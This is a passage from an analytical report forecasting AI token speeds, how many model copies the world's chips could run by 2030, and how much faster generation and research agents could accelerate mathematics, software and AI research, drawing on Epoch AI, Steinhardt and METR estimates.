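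Erdil replied that being faster at some tasks is a weaker claim than thinking faster, and that people move from the first claim to the second when they predict that AI will speed up history. This objection was strong for GPT-4, which could not do research at all, but it has weakened as the range of tasks that both humans and AI models can do has grown. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch figures as relayed by APIYI (2026), a reseller of AI model access.

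The tradeoff between quality and time per token has also shifted. It still holds between models of different sizes on the same hardware, but Astra is far more capable than GPT-4 and writes about six times as fast. Developers now often improve quality by letting a model write more tokens instead of spending longer on each one. Erdil is still right that speeds should be compared at equal quality, but time per token no longer accounts for most of the extra time that higher quality takes. Timing the whole task accounts for both the time per token and the number of tokens.

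### How much work a token does

If delays for other software are left aside, the time a model spends on a task is:

time = tokens needed ÷ tokens per second

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 70% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for equivalent tasks, as APIYI reports. When Astra came out in September, it wrote about 30 tokens per second by default, a little over half of Sol's 54. Suppose Sol needs 90,000 tokens for a programming task:

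| Model | Tokens needed | Tokens per second | Time | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90,000 | 54 | 28 minutes | $1.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, at release | 27,000 | 30 | 15 minutes | $1.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra at exactly half of Sol's speed | 27,000 | 27 | 17 minutes | $1.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, after October | 27,000 | 50 | 9 minutes | $1.35 |

At release, Astra finishes this task in just over half the time Sol takes, even though Sol generates far more tokens per minute. Astra uses one token for every 3.3 of Sol's, so its 30 tokens per second are equivalent to about 100 of Sol's. It would still finish first at any speed above 16 tokens per second. Astra also costs less for this task, even though its price per token is 2.5 times as high.

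The 70% is OpenAI's own average, and the saving on a particular task could be much smaller. According to another OpenAI figure relayed by APIYI, the average time to complete complex computer-use tasks fell from about 75 minutes to 40. This fits the 70% surprisingly well. If the 75 minutes was Sol's time, the expected time based on token counts and speeds at release would be 41 minutes. The close match is probably partly luck, because such tasks also include waiting for other programs.

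Astra also takes longer at higher reasoning settings because it writes more hidden tokens. Extra tokens likewise reduce a model's speed advantage over people. If a problem takes a person one hour, the person thinks 30,000 tokens by Steinhardt's baseline. A model that needs 90,000 tokens for the same problem uses three times as many. At 50 tokens per second, it writes six times as fast as the person thinks but finishes only twice as fast, in 30 minutes.

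With the baseline of 5,600 tokens per minute, the person's hour contains 336,000 tokens. The model now generates tokens at about half the human rate but needs only about a quarter as many, so it is again twice as fast. The result is always the person's time divided by the model's, because the baseline cancels out.

### Choosing a measure

Tokens per second is the right measure for comparing chips or service tiers that run the same model, and for projecting how fast future hardware could run a given model. A better test for choosing between models is to time each one on the same work and check that the results are equally good. Including a person in that test is the best way to measure how much faster than people an AI system thinks, though the result applies only to the kind of task tested.

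A typist's 120 words per minute is a better baseline for finished text than Steinhardt's 380, though it leaves out the time a person needs to decide what to write. Measuring in bits per second works well for activities with a steady stream of visible choices, such as typing, playing games or controlling a device through a brain implant.

Nobody can yet time a 2030 model on a task, so forecasts have to use tokens per minute and an assumed human rate. Using both of Korba's rates at least shows the uncertainty. The middle estimates for 2030 are then 1.3 to 14 times human speed for the default speed and 16 to 180 times for the premium tier.

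## How many tokens could all copies together generate?

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest systems could together have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the prompts. If capacity grows as fast as Epoch AI expects, the range for late 2030 is 230 billion to 9 trillion tokens per second. Even the lower rate equals the combined output of 27 billion people thinking nonstop at Steinhardt's baseline of 500 tokens per minute.

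These figures come from counting chips. In 2023, Steinhardt instead estimated how much text a model could generate with the same amount of compute needed to train it. His estimate for a 2030 model was 1.8 million human-equivalent years of work, or about 470 trillion tokens. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the world's chips in late 2030 could generate that much in about three minutes.

### Training compute as a measure of copies

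A company that has just trained a model still has the machines it trained on, and can use them to run copies. Its training budget therefore gives a rough minimum for how much work the copies could do. At 500 tokens per minute, a person who never slept would produce 263 million tokens in a year, so:

human-equivalent years = training compute ÷ (compute per token × 263 million)

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and a forward pass, which runs the model once to produce one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The compute used for training would therefore be enough to generate 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 3,400 human-equivalent years.

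A simpler calculation gives the same number. Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two. The number of parameters cancels out, so the compute used to train a model could generate roughly three tokens for each training token. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute could generate about 900 billion.

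This is why Steinhardt's estimate grows with the square root of compute. He used the Chinchilla scaling law, under which developers get the best results by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, they would train a model ten times larger on ten times as much data, and its copies could do ten times as many years of work. His forecast of 10²⁸ operations for 2030 is about 33,000 times the number used to train GPT-3, so the estimate grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180 times.

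| Step | Factor | Human-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 3,400 |
| Growth in training compute by 2030 | 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction because GPT-3 was four times too large for its budget | 4 | 2.5 million |
| Possible shortage of training text | 0.7 | 1.8 million |

Steinhardt's last step was to adjust the factor of 180 by judgment. Developers who run out of text might build larger models, which would leave fewer years of work per training run. They might also generate synthetic text or train on video. He guessed that the factor would then be between 12 and 200, most likely 100. A factor of 100 gives 1.4 million years, not 1.8 million, but the difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million, which he gave a 50% chance of being right.

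By the three-to-one rule, 1.8 million years implies about 160 trillion tokens of training data, more than 500 times what GPT-3 used. Steinhardt expected developers to find a way to use lower-quality or synthetic data.

His compute forecast now looks low. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for the Grok 4 model that xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At that growth rate, training runs would reach 10²⁸ operations in 2027 and about 150 times that by mid-2030. By the square-root rule, copies of the mid-2030 model could do more than 20 million years of work.

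The method also has a flaw that makes its estimate too high. It assumes that generating text uses the chips as efficiently as training does, but decode leaves much of their arithmetic speed unused. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes that OpenAI's machines reach 5 to 30% of their rated arithmetic speed when they run models. If training reaches 40%, Steinhardt's formula could overstate the work the same machines can do by a factor of 1.3 to 8.

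Others have used the same argument. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it, each writing ten words per second. Together, the copies would write as much as about 470,000 people at the human baseline. Steinhardt's estimate for GPT-4 was 130,000 human-equivalent years, which is consistent with this figure if the training run lasted about 100 days. *Counting AGIs* also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected the training hardware of about 2027 to run "millions of instances" of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed.

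### The example of 360,000 agents

In Steinhardt's forecast, a company could run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. It could instead run a fifth as many, or 360,000 copies, at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days.

The second case contradicts his rule for trading copies for speed, under which 125 copies become one that is 25 times as fast. By that rule, the 1.8 million copies would become 14,400, and running 360,000 at that speed would take 25 times the hardware.

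| Copies | Multiple of human speed | Years of work in 3 days | Years of work in 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5 | 72,000 | 1.8 million |
| 14,400 | 125 | 14,400 | 360,000 |
| 360,000 | 125 | 360,000 | 9 million |

Steinhardt probably divided the number of copies by five when he should have divided the total output. The 14,400 fast copies would indeed do 360,000 years of work, but it would take them 2.4 months.

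Even the first case may need more hardware than the company has. A training budget is a total amount of computation, but the number of copies that can run at once depends on how much computation the company's machines can do per second. Elsewhere Steinhardt assumed that the training run would last up to 1.2 years, which gives 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed. Running 1.8 million copies at five times human speed would take six times as many machines. At 125 times human speed, the original machines could run only 2,400 copies.

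Steinhardt also estimated the number of copies from ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023. At a few minutes of text each, that came to about 50,000 person-days of text a day, and he thought 20-fold growth to a million was plausible. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. If the average message takes 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, that is 22 million person-days of text a day.

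### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's worldwide estimate from May 2026 starts with the roughly 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and does not depend on training budgets. These racks contain 3.4 million GPUs and provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured by arithmetic speed. The estimate assumes that all these GPUs run Kimi K2.6 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

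Assuming ideal hardware, speculative decoding and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the calculation gives about 610,000 output tokens per second for a GB200 rack and 36 billion for all racks worldwide. Epoch AI adjusted its formulas to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and an even smaller share of their memory bandwidth. This lowered the estimates to 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack and 20 billion worldwide.

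| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Output tokens per minute | Equivalent people at human baseline | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.4 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 360 billion | 720 million | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 30 billion | 60 million | 14 million |

Each reply is 1,000 tokens long. The last two columns are new calculations.

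The benchmark runs used far fewer GPUs than a full rack, so the worldwide figures extrapolate the fit beyond the benchmark data. Before the adjustment, the formulas overestimated the benchmark speeds fivefold on average, though the error was smaller at high throughput.

Output falls 40-fold between the first row and the last, mainly because the racks have much more input to process. Including prompt tokens, the racks process about 180 billion tokens per second with the shortest prompts and 65 billion with the longest, a less than threefold drop.

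Agents send longer prompts than human users do. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as typical for a coding agent's request, and some requests are far longer. But Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents mostly reread text they have already processed. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and human users for 1.4 trillion.

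If the operator keeps an agent's KV cache between steps, the machine can skip most of the prefill. Epoch AI's calculation treats every request as new, so it probably underestimates how many tokens agents could generate. The saving is only partial, since the caches still take up memory and take time to read.

### Extending the estimate to 2030

Epoch AI finds that the arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips is growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It uses the slower rate for inference capacity, because in the long run the scarcer resource sets the limit. Over the five years to late 2030, growth of 3.4-fold a year multiplies capacity by about 450:

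| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second, late 2030 | Output tokens per minute | Equivalent people at human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.1 trillion | 550 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 25,000 | 2.7 trillion | 160 trillion | 330 billion |
| 128,000 | 230 billion | 14 trillion | 27 billion |

These are upper limits for one kind of use. They assume that every one of these chips runs the same trillion-parameter model all day, with no training, experiments or idle time. They also assume that models and prompts stay the same size for five years.

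Leading models already cost more to run than Kimi. GPT-5.5's output price is 7.5 times Kimi's, but Epoch AI guesses that about half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, while Kimi is sold close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run, and the same chips could generate only about a quarter as many tokens with it.

The number of equivalent people also depends on how many tokens a job takes. On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. The human baseline is 30,000 tokens of thought per hour. Counting by work done instead of tokens written would therefore reduce the 330 billion people in the middle row to between 10 and 100 billion.

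Small changes in the growth rate affect a five-year projection even more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Li's figure of 4.6-fold for running agents is higher because new chips improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

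| Growth per year | Increase in five years | Output tokens per second, 25,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 590 billion |
| 3.4-fold | 450-fold | 2.7 trillion |
| 4.6-fold | 2,100-fold | 12 trillion |

The lower half of this range is more likely, since buyers and suppliers would both struggle to sustain the faster rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring its spending to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the current US economy.

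Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. They can gain little more supply by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on new factories.

A separate estimate for 2027 gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. In the May estimate, the world's chips could serve 14 million streams with the longest prompts. Two years of growth at 3.4-fold per year would bring that to 165 million for Kimi, or 44 million for a model that costs as much to run as GPT-5.5. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates come from Epoch AI.

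Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because agents can work nights and weekends. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run.

### Will demand outrun the chips?

In May, Epoch AI estimated potential demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. It assumed that all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would use it at the Meta rate, for the low end, or the Apple rate, for the high end. Meta's employees averaged around a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi.

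Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year. Both Google's token count and an estimate for all providers by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, rose at roughly that rate. If demand grows tenfold and capacity 3.4-fold, demand gains on capacity by a factor of 2.9 each year. Starting both from Epoch AI's estimates gives the time until they meet:

| Prompt length (tokens) | If demand starts at 4 billion per second | If demand starts at 200 million per second |
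|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | Already exceeded | 10 months |

A shortage would therefore affect agents with long prompts first. The dates are rough because part of the tenfold growth came from small models that need much less hardware per token, and because the count for all providers includes prompts as well as output.

Token use cannot exceed capacity, so a shortage would mean higher prices, tighter usage limits or slower speeds. Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and the largest models to be used for work that justifies the cost, such as programming. Other users would move to smaller models, which may soon be as good as today's best. Anthropic has already cut usage quotas at peak hours and offered users incentives to work at other times.

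A shortage would also keep default speeds low, because operators would keep adding streams to their machines until the service became so slow that people stopped using it. Fast tiers would become more expensive, because each fast stream takes the place of several ordinary ones. When Pope and colleagues tested Google's largest PaLM model, one fast stream used about as much hardware as eight ordinary ones.

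The planned hardware could also generate more tokens than customers will buy. Li and Bye estimate that if leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if a fifth of the planned hardware served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Selling that much capacity would require demand to grow much faster than revenue has so far, or prices to fall.

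Both trends can hold at once. If token use grows tenfold a year and revenue fivefold, the average price per token halves each year. A surplus of computing capacity would push prices down further and leave machines partly idle. Operators could then run smaller batches, giving every user a faster stream at little extra cost.

### How much could one company keep for its own research?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, or 13 billion per minute. This figure combines two rough estimates. The first is based on the computing power OpenAI used to run models, which was 44% of its total and equivalent to 480,000 H100 GPUs. It gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second is based on the number of ChatGPT messages and gives about 20 trillion.

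At the human baseline, a person thinks roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million workers. Basing the estimate on the tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do.

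Nearly all of that output served customers. How much a company could use for its own research in 2030 depends on its share of the world's chips and how much of that share it would give to research agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a tenth is a reasonable figure for one leading company. Some of the chips a company owns may not be available for its research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out that Google rents out much of its computing power or uses it outside its AI lab.

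Dean expects 6% of a leading company's computing power to go to research agents in 2027. A company could give them more, perhaps 30%, but it would still need chips for customers, training and the experiments its agents design.

Research agents need long prompts and strong models. The following estimate, which is original to this report, therefore uses the 128,000-token row for late 2030 and a model that costs as much to run as GPT-5.5:

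| Share of the company's chips | Output tokens per second | Equivalent people at human baseline | Copies at 120 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 360 million | 44 million | 3 million |
| 30% | 1.8 billion | 220 million | 15 million |

The speed of 120 tokens per second is the middle estimate for default speed in 2030. At 1,500 tokens per second, the middle estimate for the premium tier, the same machines could run only about 70,000 to 340,000 copies under Steinhardt's rule, which is optimistic. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, these copy counts fall by almost four fifths.

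Dean's own forecast reaches this scale about three years earlier, partly because he assumes specialized chips and a much smaller model. Its summary describes a leading company running about a million copies by the end of 2027, each writing 500 words per second. At four tokens per three words, that is about 670 million tokens per second. Even 70,000 copies would be several times the workforce of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at roughly 10,000 people in 2025, not all of them researchers.

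## How much does faster generation speed up research?

Faster generation speeds up research by less than the increase in token speed, because research also involves waiting for programs, experiments and people. In a July 2026 test, a model that generated text up to 14 times faster finished professional tasks 5.6 times faster. The gain should be largest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and smallest in fields that depend on slow experiments.

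### Why speed differs from more copies

Extra copies of a model can't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the last. Suppose a project is one such chain and needs 20,000 hours of thought, about ten working years for one person. At five times human speed, the chain takes 4,000 hours, or five and a half months running around the clock, however many copies the company runs. At 125 times human speed, it takes 160 hours, or less than a week.

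Most research can be partly divided among workers, but extra workers duplicate effort and have to coordinate. One forecasting model of AI research assumes that n times as many workers produce n^0.7 times as much. Under that assumption, ten times the staff would do about five times the work, while the same staff working ten times faster would do ten times the work, as long as they had enough computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it serial labor acceleration when people do everything faster, including meetings, coding and thinking. Generating tokens faster helps less, because it speeds up only the model's writing.

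Totals such as Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months combine the models' speed with the number of copies running. Rose Hadshar compared that total with human workforces, assuming that people work 2,000 hours a year. Matching it in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. By Hadshar's count, all the world's AI researchers together do nearly 200 years of work per day. Steinhardt's forecast implies about 25,000 years per day, over 120 times as much.

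In Steinhardt's forecast, the factor of 120 combines a factor of 5 from speed and about 24 from the number of workers. With the exponent of 0.7, 24 times as many workers produce about nine times as much, so AI research would go about 46 times faster rather than 120. Even that assumes that the models can do every part of the job and that computing power for experiments grows along with the workforce.

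### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a share p of the original time becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

The speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large k becomes. For example, if half of a job can't be accelerated, the whole job can't go more than twice as fast.

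Er reports that on 31 July Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval's professional tasks in OpenAI's Codex under both Standard and Ultrafast, with reasoning set to medium each time. The tasks finished 5.6 times faster under Ultrafast. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, the formula implies that token generation took 88% of the time under Standard and everything else took 12%.

A task that used to take 100 minutes would then take about 18. Generation would fall from 88 minutes to about 6, while the other 12 minutes would stay the same and make up about two thirds of the total. Those 12 minutes probably include running programs, reading files and waiting for the network. Even with instant generation, the task would still take 12 minutes, so the maximum speedup is about 8.3 times.

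However, the 14-fold figure is an advertised maximum. If Ultrafast averaged only ten times the Standard speed during the test, other work took 9% of the original time and the limit is about 11-fold. If it averaged eight times, the limit is about 16-fold. A tester would have to record both how long the model spent writing and how long each task took to find the limit.

Cerebras also timed two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Sol Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol finished the exam about seven times faster, although it generated text about 11 times faster.

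This is weaker evidence than the GDPval test. The two models ran in different agent programs and may have written different numbers of tokens per question, so the result doesn't isolate token speed. Cerebras, which sells the faster service, ran both tests. The exam's questions are also independent, so 2,500 copies of Fable 5 working at once could finish it in the time the slowest question takes. A long programming task, in which each change depends on the last test result, would show the value of fast generation much better.

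Amdahl's law can also understate the gain, because it assumes that people work the same way at any speed. An OpenAI researcher told Cerebras that tasks which used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to something else. People who stay with a problem don't have to spend time getting back into it, and a test of the model alone would not measure that saving.

### Steinhardt's three obstacles in 2026

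In 2023, Steinhardt named three obstacles to using a large digital workforce for research. Models would have different skills from people, experiments would take time and computing power, and people would have to steer the models.

Coding agents are still better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often they complete tasks from the company's researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

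AI agents are also weak at choosing what to investigate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls frontier agents' poor performance on such work an unresolved bottleneck. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the study sampled, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

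Models have become much more autonomous. In 2023, Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. By September 2026, OpenAI had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

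Success rates limit the value of speed in the same way as Amdahl's law does. Suppose a person redoes from scratch every task that the agent can't finish alone. Even if the agent worked instantly and checking its work took no time, the person would still spend time on the failures:

| OpenAI's research tasks | Finished without help | Maximum speedup with an instant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work, March | 23% | 1.3 |
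| 2–4 hours of human work, October | 46% | 1.9 |
| 4–8 hours of human work, March | 13% | 1.1 |
| 4–8 hours of human work, October | 35% | 1.5 |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% | 4.8 |
| Writing inference and serving code, August to October | 25% | 1.3 |

The last column is a new calculation. It is too pessimistic where the agent needs only a short correction, and too optimistic where mistakes are hard to find. OpenAI also cautions that researchers changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

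Faster generation can raise the success rate if it gives an agent time for more attempts. If each attempt has a 46% chance of success, three independent attempts would succeed at least once in 84% of cases. In practice, a model often repeats its mistakes, and extra attempts help only if someone can easily tell which one worked.

Benchmark scores overstate how independently agents can work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

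Generation speed more directly affects how long experiments take. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them run several rounds during the working day instead. If a 12-hour batch sped up as much as the GDPval tasks did, it would take just over two hours, enough for three or four rounds a day. But if 10 of the 12 hours were spent training a model, generating text 14 times faster would shorten only the other two, and the batch would still take more than 10 hours and run overnight.

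### Which fields gain most?

Steinhardt expected mathematics to benefit most, because mathematicians need no data from the outside world and can tell when they have proved a theorem. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. The model can try an argument, read the error message and try again without waiting for a person. The checker takes some time, and somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

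Software developers get similar feedback from builds and automated tests. A small program might take seconds to test and a large one an hour, so the gain from faster generation depends heavily on the project. Teams can often shorten the wait by running only the relevant tests or spreading them over more machines.

In machine learning, an agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, while the training run takes hours or weeks. The length of that run depends on the number and speed of the chips, so a faster agent doesn't shorten it. In laboratory science, cells still need time to grow and patients still need time to respond to a drug. Faster generation mainly helps with reading papers, planning experiments and analyzing data.

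The next table applies Amdahl's law to each case. Apart from the GDPval figure, the shares are illustrative assumptions:

| Kind of work | Share of time spent generating tokens | Gain at 10 times token speed | Gain at 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with machine-checked proofs | 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| GDPval office tasks | 88% | 4.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Software with builds and tests | 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
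| Machine learning with training runs | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Laboratory science | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Increasing generation speed from 10 to 100 times the baseline more than doubles the research speedup in mathematics but barely changes it in machine learning. A machine learning lab that already has a fast model would gain more from shortening its training runs than from making the model faster.

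### Does compute for experiments cap the gain in AI research?

AI research needs ideas and computing power to test them. If more ideas can't make up for a lack of computing power, a million fast agents would soon run out of chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without new hardware.

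Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra labor is useless without extra compute. Above 1, more labor can make up for a shortage of compute. A common formula for research output is:

output = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labor^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. This table holds compute fixed and gives both inputs equal weight:

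| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. By this estimate, labor can replace compute fairly easily.

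They then measured compute in units of near-frontier experiments, which are test runs close in size to the best current models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers can make almost no progress without more large experiments.

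We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed much over time, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu find that, with σ below 1 and no new hardware, progress could grow explosively only if each proportional improvement made the next one easier to find. They consider that implausible because it would mean human researchers alone could cause explosive growth. With σ above 1, explosive growth is possible even if ideas become somewhat harder to find.

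Better research methods could loosen the limit. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant, but capable agents might learn more from small experiments than people do. They could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early.

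A thought experiment shows another weakness of the cap. Imagine a company with all of OpenAI's chips and a single slow researcher. Under the formula, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, hiring thousands more researchers could at most double the company's progress, which is absurd. The weights describe a company at one balance of labor and compute, so the limit depends on how short of labor the company already is. Nobody has measured that balance well for a leading AI company.

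Compute appears to be scarce at OpenAI. In August, after new security rules restricted work on Astra, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. That same week, researchers shifted enough chips to other models to offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

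In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep frontier agents. If 60% of the staff with agents can match the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With σ equal to 1, the two answers imply that agents raise the team's total output by about 23%, because its compute stays the same. These answers are guesses, but they show how a large gain for each researcher can become a small one for the project.

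Fast agents also compete with experiments for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for running agents as separate inputs, either of which can run short. Faster generation uses more hardware per token, so a company that speeds up all its agents has fewer chips left for the experiments those agents design.

### What AI companies have measured so far

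Agent use has grown much faster than any measure of research results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, four times the figure for mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Each day, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher.

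Grendel1209 (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI rose about eightfold while experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. A shortage of chips could explain this gap, but so could larger experiments or code that nobody needed.

A research note by METR (2026) offers a way to convert extra code into research speed. If β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding and g is how much faster they now code, then:

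researcher speedup = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how well code can replace other work, such as planning experiments. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law. METR applies the general formula to Anthropic, whose contributors on average produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, the formula gives a speedup of 2.7 to 2.9 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If coding took a quarter of their time, the speedup at σ = 1 is only 1.7. The real gain is probably lower, because the formula assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code and leaves out compute for experiments.

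METR has also tried to measure how much faster AI models are improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed benchmark scores, computing power and interviews. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8).

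Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which would mean that AI alone made progress there about 1.7 times as fast.

This is the best available evidence that AI assistance already speeds up AI research, but it doesn't separate the contribution of faster output from those of better models and more agents. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how it dealt with the shortage of compute.

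### Human review

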